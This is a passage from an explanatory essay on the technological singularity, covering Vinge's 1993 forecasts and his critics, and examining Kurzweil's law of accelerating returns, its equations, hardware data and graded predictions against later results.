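Landis also asked the panel how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that it couldn't, if designing something means understanding it as well as a person understands a cabinet. He expected programmers to let their tools generate partial solutions, then pick out those that worked and do more of the same, without entirely understanding the steps. He added that parents don't understand their children either. His account of programming fits the later practice of training neural networks rather well, since developers set up the training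 and test the result but can't explain most of what happens inside the network.

### Enhancing people instead

Vinge observed that people who talked about superhuman intelligence usually had AI in mind. He thought "intelligence amplification", his name for improving people or connecting them with machines, was very likely a much easier route than AI. He reasoned that the hardest problems of building a mind have already been solved in the human brain, so adding to the brain ought to be easier than working out what we are and then building all of it into a machine. He thought a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

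Many of his proposed projects were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and portable devices that would let people use networks away from their desks. The internet impressed him most, and he thought people vastly underestimated its power. Other projects involved the body. He thought a direct link to the brain would help stroke victims even if it carried only 100 bits a second. Connecting a computer to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how the brain processes vision and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. He suggested that the electrodes might work better if they were present while the brain was forming, and that researchers could try this on animal embryos.

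These difficulties count against his claim that amplification is easier. Evolution produced the brain, but the brain has no convenient place to attach a device. In 2026 brain implants are still mostly experimental devices for people with paralysis and similar conditions, while AI has advanced much further. AI has also overtaken amplification in chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult computers, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

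Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification was also safer, but reported that he hadn't. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge argued that millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly, and that an enhanced person would keep that inheritance. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with a core "based on fang and talon". He was sure only that amplification deserved consideration and might give people more options.

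### How bad, and how good

Vinge thought extinction was possible, but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He expected a posthuman world to use minds at the human level as parts of larger minds or of machines. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like us, but with a single-mindedness that would put a person today in a mental hospital. He took some hope from the rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He remembered hearing about it in the 1960s and credited it to Good, but in his list of sources he asked readers to help him find where Good had said it. Most of his friends didn't believe in the rule, since it is hard to say what the stronger party gains from it.

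Vinge worried even about the best outcome, in which people became their own successors and could live as long as the universe. He thought a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, so an immortal would have to keep growing, until it had little fellow feeling for the person it had once been. It might also exchange thoughts directly with other minds, or copy and merge parts of itself. He concluded that such a world was too different to judge by ideas of good and evil that assume separate, lasting individuals.

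### The forecast and the test for failure

Vinge believed people would create greater-than-human intelligence "during the next thirty years", or by March 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years. So that nobody could keep moving the date, Vinge added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

The thirty-year version of Vinge's prediction has failed, since nobody had built such a mind by 2023. The more careful version is still open, with a little over four years left as of October 2026. Today's leading AI systems beat most people on many difficult tests of mathematics and programming, and AI companies use them to help develop their successors. But people still set the research goals, and researchers don't agree that any system is more intelligent than people in general. Vinge's window looks much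 less far-fetched now than it did in 1993, although he didn't say how anyone would recognise the event. If getting full marks on an intelligence test with the help of a workstation makes a person superhuman, the event had already happened when he wrote.

Vinge also described what he expected to see if the singularity never happened. In 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on building a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware as powerful as the brain was 10 to 40 years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge thought that if this minority or the philosophical critics of machine minds were right, there might never be a singularity. Instead, hardware performance would begin to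 level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

Computing power would grow by a factor of ten billion in about 33 doublings, or 50 years if it doubles every 18 months. So Vinge's "never" depends on that growth levelling off.

Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, at about the date Vinge gave for a flattening, but the main cause was heat, not the difficulty of design. Chip makers responded by putting several processors on one chip, and the number of transistors continued to grow. No team could place billions of transistors by hand, so engineers describe what a circuit should do and software works out most of the layout.

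Vinge's sign of failure therefore didn't appear, and by his own test the singularity remains possible. But this is weak evidence that it is coming. Chip makers automated much of their design work with specialised programs that nobody would call awake, decades before AI systems could hold a conversation. Hardware can evidently keep improving for a long time without a superhuman mind. Vinge continued to take the alternative seriously. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

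### Can anyone see past it?

Vinge calls the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Taken literally, this conflicts with his predictions that posthuman minds will communicate at very high speeds and be able to copy and merge parts of themselves. It also conflicts with his claim that people are free to set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche. Setting them well requires at least some idea of where different pushes lead, and he concedes that the right push may not be clear.

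In *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) objected to defining the singularity by unpredictability, because whether it occurred would then depend on the observer. It would not occur for anyone who found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if computing power exploded and everything else happened as described. Finney (1998) similarly argued that although we may be like ants to posthuman minds, ants successfully predict some of what people do.

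The economist Robin Hanson, who organised a public discussion of the essay, had a different complaint, about its timing. Hanson (1998) argued that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine if they kept improving their technology for a billion years. He found Vinge's claim radical because Vinge expected superhuman machines to arrive within a few decades and the transformation to take only a few years more.

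In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said this left the form of the posthuman world completely open. He liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson replied that he had been wrong to assume Vinge's concept was specific enough to discuss.

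The reply answers Bostrom, since "less understandable" allows for some successful predictions. But it drops the idea of a wall across the future, which made the 1983 column striking. It also leaves open how much less understandable progress would become, which again depends on whether strong superhumanity exists.

### Who took up the word

The idea spread first among science-fiction writers. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a story by Marc Stiegler, published in the magazine Analog in 1989, four years before the symposium. In it, a character asks another about "Singularity" and credits it to Vinge. By spring 1994, Science Fiction Eye was mocking people who talked excitedly about it, as if they had caught an illness. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", according to the SF Encyclopedia.

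Transhumanists took it up in the same years. In September 1997, Bostrom replied to someone who used the word "as Vinge does". For the 1998 discussion, Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, reported inviting 34 people to comment and getting 13 responses. The debate then moved to the Extropians' mailing list. Good, Minsky and Moravec were among those invited, but none of them is among the eight contributors to the version reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), though they may just have been busy. These documents are good evidence that Vinge influenced novelists and transhumanists, but they contain little to show that he changed what AI laboratories worked on.

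In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later called the essay "seminal" and said the idea's popularity began with it and continued with Kurzweil and others. In April 2011, the New Yorker presented the phrase "the Singularity" as Kurzweil's in a passage about computers winning at chess and quiz shows.

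## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil came to the subject as an inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition software. He had noticed that most inventions fail because of bad timing rather than because engineers can't get them to work. He began charting how fast chips, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design for the components that would be on sale when a product was ready. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) compared timing an invention to catching a wave at the right moment when surfing.

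During the 1990s he turned the charts into a theory, the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological progress speeds up exponentially because each advance helps to make the next. He included it in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, whose readers included Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay for his own website, set out the whole argument with equations.

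Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, says that Kurzweil "seized on" Vinge's metaphor of the singularity. Kurzweil changed the metaphor so that the singularity is the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, where progress looks infinite to unenhanced people although the growth rates are still finite. He thinks people can say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

### Better tools, more money and new methods

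Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and thinks both speed up because each stage produces methods that the next can use. DNA recorded designs that worked, so later evolution could build on them. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, when Kurzweil wrote a short restatement titled Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns), computers were working out many details of their successors.

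Kurzweil claims that "order" grows, and he defines it as information that fits a purpose. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds data but no order. A theory that ties several others together can have more order even though it is simpler. The distinction is sensible, but he offers no way to compare order across different purposes, and most of his evidence concerns things that are easier to count, such as calculations per second.

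Spending on computing creates a second feedback loop. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, and some of that money goes into improving it. Kurzweil uses this loop to explain why the growth rate itself rises.

Kurzweil accepts that any single method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually stops improving. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, levelling off as the logistic curve does. As it matures, investors put money into its replacement, which is usually already in use somewhere. By about 1960, engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still keep a vacuum inside, but transistors had already found a market in portable radios. The transistor then began a new S-curve, and Kurzweil argues that a series of such curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

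That last step depends on the replacements arriving on time. Suppose each method improves computing a thousandfold before it gives out. If each takes 20 years, the average improvement is 41 per cent a year. If the next one takes 40 years to achieve the same gain, the average over that period falls to 19 per cent. Pressure from investors gives engineers a good reason to look for a replacement, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

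### Five ways of computing

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It tracks price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, which he measures in calculations per second per $1,000. He counts five paradigms:

1. electromechanical calculators, such as those the US census used in 1890
2. machines built from relays (electrically operated switches)
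3. vacuum-tube computers, including the one that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS
4. computers built from separate transistors
5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the fifth of Kurzweil's computing paradigms. He expected it to end by 2019, after which three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over.

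Exponential growth makes a straight line on this kind of chart, but Kurzweil's line bends upwards. He reports that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by about 2000. This continued growth is good evidence that it didn't depend on any one method. But four changes of method are a small sample, and computing may be unusual. Kurzweil adds charts for memory, DNA sequencing and the internet, but most of these are also information technologies.

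### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second. That gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's later figure. Ten billion brains would together make 2 × 10^26 calculations a second. This total hardly changes while machines keep improving, so he expects most thinking to take place outside biological brains well before the end of the century.

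Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines rather than lose to them. He thought that by about 2030 engineers would be able to build nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Billions would travel through the brain's capillaries, where they could scan every neural connection up close, replace signals from the senses with those of a virtual world, and link neurons to one another or to artificial networks. Later in the century, he thought, there would be no clear distinction between an enhanced person and a machine based on a scan of one.

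Kurzweil considers such a civilisation still human, because people and their technology would have produced it. That is partly a choice about how to use the word "human", and it doesn't settle Good's question of how to keep the machines under control. Kurzweil says that superhuman intelligences will look like "transcendent servants" to people who stay biological, and that serving these people will take only a trivial share of the intelligences' capacity. But he gives little reason why the intelligences would go on serving. He does accept the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that self-replicating technologies could be catastrophic.

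Kurzweil is more careful about whether a copied person would survive. Suppose a machine scans Ray in his sleep and builds a perfect copy. The copy will claim to be Ray, but the old Ray is still there and won't agree to be disposed of. Suppose instead that surgeons replace his brain a few neurons at a time, and neither he nor his friends ever notice a change. The result is still the same as making the copy and then destroying the original. Kurzweil doesn't resolve the puzzle, but he points out that the particles in a body are always changing, so ordinary survival is a little like the gradual replacement.

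### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

The essay's most famous claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil reaches this number by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The exact number depends on which rate you use for each decade.

If each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the first ten years count as 20 years of progress, the next ten as 40, and the last ten as 10,240. The total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate instead rises continuously from today's level, the total is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) from year 0 to year 100, which is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years.

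| Rate charged | Progress in the century | Time needed for the first 100 years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| each decade's opening rate | 10,230 years | 34 years |
| continuously rising rate | about 14,800 years | 30 years |
| each decade's closing rate | 20,460 years | 25 years |

Kurzweil also says that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 years, which fits the bottom row. Using closing rates overstates the total by more than a third, but this hardly matters for a claim about orders of magnitude. The assumed doubling time matters far more, since the continuous total falls to about 900 years if the rate doubles every 20 years.

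Projecting the same rule into the past conflicts with Kurzweil's own account of history. If the rate doubled every decade, a change that took five years in 2000 would have taken about 5,000 years in 1900, but Kurzweil says that a major change took only a century or two in the year 1000. He could answer that doublings used to take longer, since he says elsewhere that the acceleration has itself increased. In that case the ten-year doubling is an estimate for the present, and he needs a separate reason to project it over the next hundred years.

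In the 2005 book he illustrated the rule differently, saying that the twentieth century had achieved about 20 years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000, that the next 20 years' worth would take 14 years, and that the 20 after that would take only seven. Bess takes this sequence literally in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his own books, and argues that it soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, progress would indeed be infinite by 2028. A rate that doubles every decade instead gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their sum grows without limit.

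The meaning of a year of progress is less clear. Faster computing does not necessarily speed up everything else to the same degree. In the economist William Nordhaus's growth model, the key question is how far information can replace conventional inputs to production. *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth* (Nordhaus, 2015) reported several tests and concluded that the singularity was not near.

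### The model and its wrong solution

Kurzweil's equations deal only with computing. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is price-performance. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. This is the p = 1 case of the growth equation, so W and V both grow exponentially.

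To explain why his chart bends upwards, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially on its own as e^(at). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by price-performance. With all the constants collected into K, this becomes:

dW/dt = K·e^(at)·W

Dividing by W turns the left side into the growth rate of W, which is also the slope of its logarithm:

d(ln W)/dt = K·e^(at)

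ln W = (K/a)·e^(at) + constant

So the logarithm of knowledge grows exponentially. That makes knowledge itself, and therefore price-performance, a double exponential.

In 2001 Kurzweil printed a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and called it a double exponential. It is actually an exponential of t squared, Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), because raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents. Its growth rate rises linearly. If the rate is 1 after ten years, it is 2 after twenty, 3 after thirty and 4 after forty, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential with the same first two values would continue to 4 and 8. The printed formula would solve his equation only if spending rose in proportion to time, but he had assumed that it rises exponentially.

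Kurzweil printed the right solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book of that year. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, repeated the error in his review of mathematical models of the singularity, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), which gave Kurzweil's solution as exp(Ct²) and called it a double exponential.

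The slip didn't affect the forecasts, because Kurzweil took his dates from a separate curve that he had fitted to the data:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This formula really is a double exponential. It gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. Setting its result equal to Kurzweil's estimate for one brain gives 2023, the date he published.

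Kurzweil also uses the curve to answer people who think he underestimates the brain's computing power. If a brain does a thousand times as much computing as he supposes, the date is delayed by only about nine years, and if it does a million times as much, the delay is about 17 years. The delays are so short because the curve keeps getting steeper.

### Milestones chosen in hindsight

Kurzweil believes that computing is only the latest part of a much longer acceleration. To show this, he charts milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, plotting how long ago each happened against the time until the next. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

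The obvious objection is that people remember more about recent times. A list might include both the personal computer and the web, which are 14 years apart, but no one picks out two Stone Age events that close together. Sandberg adds that recent events may seem more dramatic than they are, and that people easily choose points that fit their expectations, even without meaning to.

Kurzweil replied that the line doesn't depend on his choice of events. He combined 15 lists, including those of Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same trend with more scatter. This answers the charge that he rigged his own list, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the list-makers share. The lists also aren't fully independent, since two of them are credited to Theodore Modis, a physicist who had collected turning points from other people's work.

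The line also implies a finite-time singularity at about the time Kurzweil drew the chart, whereas he wants it to show exponential growth leading to a singularity decades later. The gap between the first life and the first complex cells was about two billion years, roughly half the time from the first life until now. The gap between the personal computer and the web was also about half the time from the personal computer to the present. If every gap is half the remaining time, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present day. A historian with the same bias towards recent events who drew up such a list in 1500 would probably have found a singularity in 1500.

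Modis, one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics, called his book one of the most serious publications on the subject in *The Singularity Myth* (2005), but accused him of "para-science" for neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty. Modis had fitted one very large S-curve to his own milestones, placing the present near the curve's midpoint. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve puts the next one at around 2033. Predicting the dates of milestones is a better test than choosing milestones afterwards, but somebody still has to decide what counts, and another observer might well accept smartphones or deep learning.

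### How much of the curve is left?

Modis (2011) also objected, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, that every real exponential is the early part of some S-curve. Kurzweil often says that technology is reaching the "knee" of its curve, where growth begins to look explosive. Modis places the knee at no more than about 13 per cent of the eventual ceiling. At that point an S-curve has fallen 13 per cent below its initial exponential, and the difference is becoming visible. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concluded that only about a tenfold increase remains from there.

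Kurzweil uses "the knee" to mean the stage at which people notice a trend. Where that falls depends on the scale of the chart, because a pure exponential has the same shape everywhere. Modis uses the term to mean the point where the trend starts to bend. A curve that still looks exponential could be at 10 per cent of its ceiling or at a billionth of it, so the tenfold limit applies only if technology has already reached Modis's knee.

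Kurzweil replies that Modis is right about each method but not about the series of methods. He accepts that physics must limit the whole series, but calculates that computing won't approach that limit this century.

### Does knowledge turn evenly into computing power?

The equation V = C1·W means that doubling what people know about building computers (W) doubles what the computers can do (V). Kurzweil calls this conservative because, he says, better wiring and a better processor design multiply each other's effects, so knowledge should produce more than a proportional gain.

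Moravec had tried that stronger assumption two years earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In his model, each addition to knowledge, W, multiplies computing power, V, so V = e^W. While people do the research at a steady pace, W rises linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers do the research instead, dW/dt = e^W, and both W and V reach infinity in a finite time.

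Kurzweil rejected that outcome because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge, and because his data fitted a double exponential. He proposed a milder extra term, on the theory that a network of n users is worth n·log n. This gives dW/dt = W + W·ln W, whose solution he printed as exp(e^t). Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* gives the correct solution, exp(e^t − 1), which differs from Kurzweil's only by a constant factor.

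The assumption could also be too generous. If computing power grew only with the square root of knowledge, so that doubling it took four times as much knowledge, the same model would make computing power rise in a straight line. The exponential growth therefore comes from the assumption of proportionality, which the general argument about evolution does not justify. Sandberg raises a similar doubt about Kurzweil's assumption that spending grows at its own fixed rate, since new knowledge ought to make the economy richer and so raise spending. With any such feedback, the model reaches infinity at a finite date, which is the result Kurzweil wanted to avoid.

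### The complexity brake and the software of intelligence

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They argued that as scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. They called this the complexity brake, and thought it would slow research on human thinking in particular. They argued that without that research, nobody could write the software for a human-level machine, even with faster hardware.

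Kurzweil's own figures contain some evidence of diminishing returns to spending on computing. In his model, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to spending. On his fitted curve, that growth rate rose only about 1.8-fold between 1950 and 2000, so spending should have risen 1.8-fold too. But by his own account, computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s into an industry with revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year. Each dollar must therefore have bought a far smaller percentage improvement than before. Growth still sped up because spending rose so much, but spending on computing can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

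In his reply to Allen and Greaves in the same magazine, Kurzweil argued, as he had in 2001, that the brain is less complicated than it looks. A full description of one person's brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the human genome contains only about a billion. Most of those are repetitive, which leaves about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. The brain's initial design must therefore be fairly compact, and the rest comes from repetition and learning. This is a good argument against the idea that researchers must understand every connection separately. But a short description can still be hard to understand, and a genome builds a brain only with the help of a living cell and a developing body.

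Kurzweil thought the singularity would require software as well as hardware. AI Impacts, a research group, points out in its summary of the 2005 book that he leaves software out of his dated prediction for the singularity but elsewhere calls it "even more critical" than hardware. He expected brain scans to supply the software. His example was a program by Lloyd Watts that imitates several stages of human hearing and can locate and identify sounds.

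He also argued that software improves exponentially, citing speech recognition, his own industry, as an example. Between 1985 and 2000 the price of a program fell from $5,000 to $50, and its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000. But his table rates accuracy only as "poor", "fair" and "good", so it can't show whether the quality that mattered most to users improved exponentially.

Muehlhauser and Salamon avoided the dispute when they argued that an intelligence explosion is possible. They declined to assume that Moore's law would continue, that progress would be exponential or that better hardware would bring better software. Good's argument doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, since it begins with a machine that can already design better machines.

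Kurzweil's 2001 essay had briefly described another way to get the software, which was to train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read the world's books and journals. He thought copying the brain was more compelling. The developers of the leading AI systems of the 2020s mostly took the neural network approach, and they needed much less knowledge of how people think than either Kurzweil or his critics had expected.

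## Kurzweil's law and forecasts checked against the record

Kurzweil published his formula for the growth of computing power in January 2001, so it can now be compared with more than 25 years of results. It gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023, 5 × 10^16 for 2025 and 10^17 for 2026. By 2026, the doubling time in the formula is below 11 months.

### The curve and a graphics card

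In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at $1,999. It runs faster when the arithmetic is less precise. It does about 105 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers and about 1,680 trillion with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values but are often good enough for running a neural network. Nvidia advertises twice the 4-bit speed, which the card reaches only when half the numbers in the network are zero, in a set pattern.

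| What counts as one calculation | Speed per $1,000 | Shortfall against the formula | Years behind the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 32-bit operation | 5.2 × 10^13 | 960-fold | 9.3 |
| a 4-bit multiplication and addition together | 4.2 × 10^14 | 120-fold | 6.4 |
| a 4-bit operation | 8.4 × 10^14 | 60-fold | 5.4 |
| a 4-bit operation, at the advertised speed | 1.7 × 10^15 | 30-fold | 4.5 |

The second row is closest to what Kurzweil meant. From 2000 onwards, he assumed "neural net connection calculations", which multiply a signal by the strength of a connection and add the result to a running total. He thought these would be at least 100 times cheaper than a Pentium chip's ordinary arithmetic, an advantage equal to about six years of progress. But he had fitted the formula to twentieth-century machines doing ordinary arithmetic, and it has no jump in 2000. The change of definition therefore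 gave his forecast a hundredfold allowance, and it still missed by a factor of 120. On this card, switching from 32-bit operations to 4-bit connections gains a factor of eight.

The comparison favors Kurzweil in one respect, since $1,999 covered only the card and many buyers paid more. Critics have sometimes judged him more harshly. The 1999 book predicted that by 2019 a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would match the brain's computing power. A blog post, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compared this with an Apple iMac Pro at 11 trillion operations a second and put the shortfall at about 1,000-fold. The post's figures imply a shortfall of 1,800-fold, but they count ordinary arithmetic, which Kurzweil had said he wasn't counting.

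*The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 book, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. His 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period. The newer figure works out at one doubling every 16 months, which is also the rate he gives elsewhere in the book. The line on his logarithmic chart, which curved upwards in the 2001 version, is now "roughly straight", so his own account no longer includes double exponential growth.

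Computing kept getting much cheaper for two more decades, which many people had doubted. But Kurzweil's chart follows the best machine at each date. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch looked at 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled only about every two and a half years. They left out the gains from lower precision, which are real but can't continue for long, because halving the length of a 4-bit number twice leaves a single bit.

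Supercomputers came closer to Kurzweil's dates. He expected them to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for one brain, by 2010. The fastest machine that year reached about an eighth of that, and the record passed his figure in 2013. Starting from the second row of the table, the computing power that $1,000 buys must double another 5.6 times to reach the brain milestone. That would take until 2032 at Kurzweil's newer rate and until about 2039 at Epoch's.

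Even so, the brain's computing power is more uncertain than the chip's. Moravec estimated it at 10^14 operations per second, and the card already delivers four times that per $1,000. Nordhaus cites 10^18, which is 50 times Kurzweil's figure.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Kurzweil attributed the rising growth rate to rising spending on computing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examined how much progress the extra spending had produced. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of chip researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

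Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014, and the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 per cent a year. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 per cent a year. On average, each of the 21 or 22 doublings took about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

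These figures are compatible with exponential growth, but they count against Kurzweil's explanation that each advance makes the next one easier. Chip designers had better tools in 2014 than in 1971, but their problems grew harder more quickly than the tools improved, and companies kept up by hiring more people.

Teresa Fort and colleagues replied in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They followed patenting by American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, while the link between a firm's patents and its growth had stayed fairly stable. They concluded that growth had slowed for reasons unrelated to patenting. Their findings seriously challenge the result for the whole economy, although patents are a rough measure of ideas. They cast much less doubt on the chip figures, which compare research with a physical quantity, the number of transistors.

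The chip figures are also a limited guide to the future, because the 14 per cent rise in difficulty matters a great deal while people do the research but much less if machines take over. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, where computers do the research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If each were also 14 per cent harder, it would take 57 per cent as long, which still leads to a finite-time singularity.

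### Grading the predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* described everyday life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for people to check its predictions. Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent, for the book's 2009 predictions, and 127 out of 147 in a wider count that included his other books.

Armstrong (2013) got very different results in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited graders from LessWrong and a futurology forum on Reddit. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, 18 people volunteered and nine graded statements, each in a different random order. They judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, judged 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

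Some of the gap comes from how people divide up a text. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. The graders counted this as two predictions, and one grader reported marking the first false and the second true. A forecaster can therefore get half marks for a failed prediction by adding that everything else will stay the same. Splitting can also lower a score, because one technology that fails to arrive may make several statements false. Readers also disagree about whether "computers do X" means that such a computer is on sale or that most people own one.

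Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because many of the statements were specific. He is probably right, but nobody knows what the chance rate is. A useful test would compare Kurzweil's forecasts with other people's from 1999, marked by the same graders, but nobody seems to have done this.

The predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong had 34 graders assess 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Only five statements received the same rating from everyone who graded them. All five were rated false, and all concerned virtual reality or remote touch. The statement rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. A more impressive success was the forecast that people would use nearly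 unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

Kurzweil may simply have been early, and many of his predictions should stay true once they come true. The grades for remote meetings and lessons had to change within a year, though because of a pandemic. One reader of the 2013 results noticed that, in both sets of predictions, Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology. This is odd because he argued mainly from hardware. Speech recognition and translation apps arrived only a few years before the 2019 deadline, but computers made of carbon nanotubes didn't arrive.

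### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's best-known open forecast also concerns software. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it could hold a text conversation that people could not tell from one with a human. He has kept that date since, including in the 2024 book. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice.

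Turing never specified the details of his test, so the two men wrote their own rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

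These rules are demanding partly because, strangely, they require a machine to hide much of what it can do. As Kurzweil says, a machine that solved any mathematics problem instantly would give itself away. An AI company might build a system far more capable than the judges and still lose the bet because it had trained the system to admit that it was an AI.

As of late 2026, the forecast has already come true on a loose version of the test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was human. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular sort of person, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions. A two-hour test with a judge who is looking for a machine would be much harder, and the bet runs until the end of 2029.

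If Kurzweil's forecast is taken to mean AGI, current estimates fall on both sides of his date, 2029. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, typically defines AGI as a system better than the best human at any cognitive task. It says that some of the foundation's own scholars, using looser definitions, think AGI has already arrived. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, one that passes a text-based Turing test and does well on a few other tests. It gave October 2032 for a stronger system, which must also pass a two-hour test with images and audio and assemble a complicated model car. So 2029 is still early by the more demanding definitions, but it no longer seems eccentric, as it did in 1999.

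### What 2045 depends on

Kurzweil's other date, 2045 for the singularity, has held up less well. In 2024 he described the singularity as the time when people will have merged with AI and expanded their minds millions of times over. He based the date on the hardware curve, calculating in his 2005 book that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second and a year's worth of new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains.

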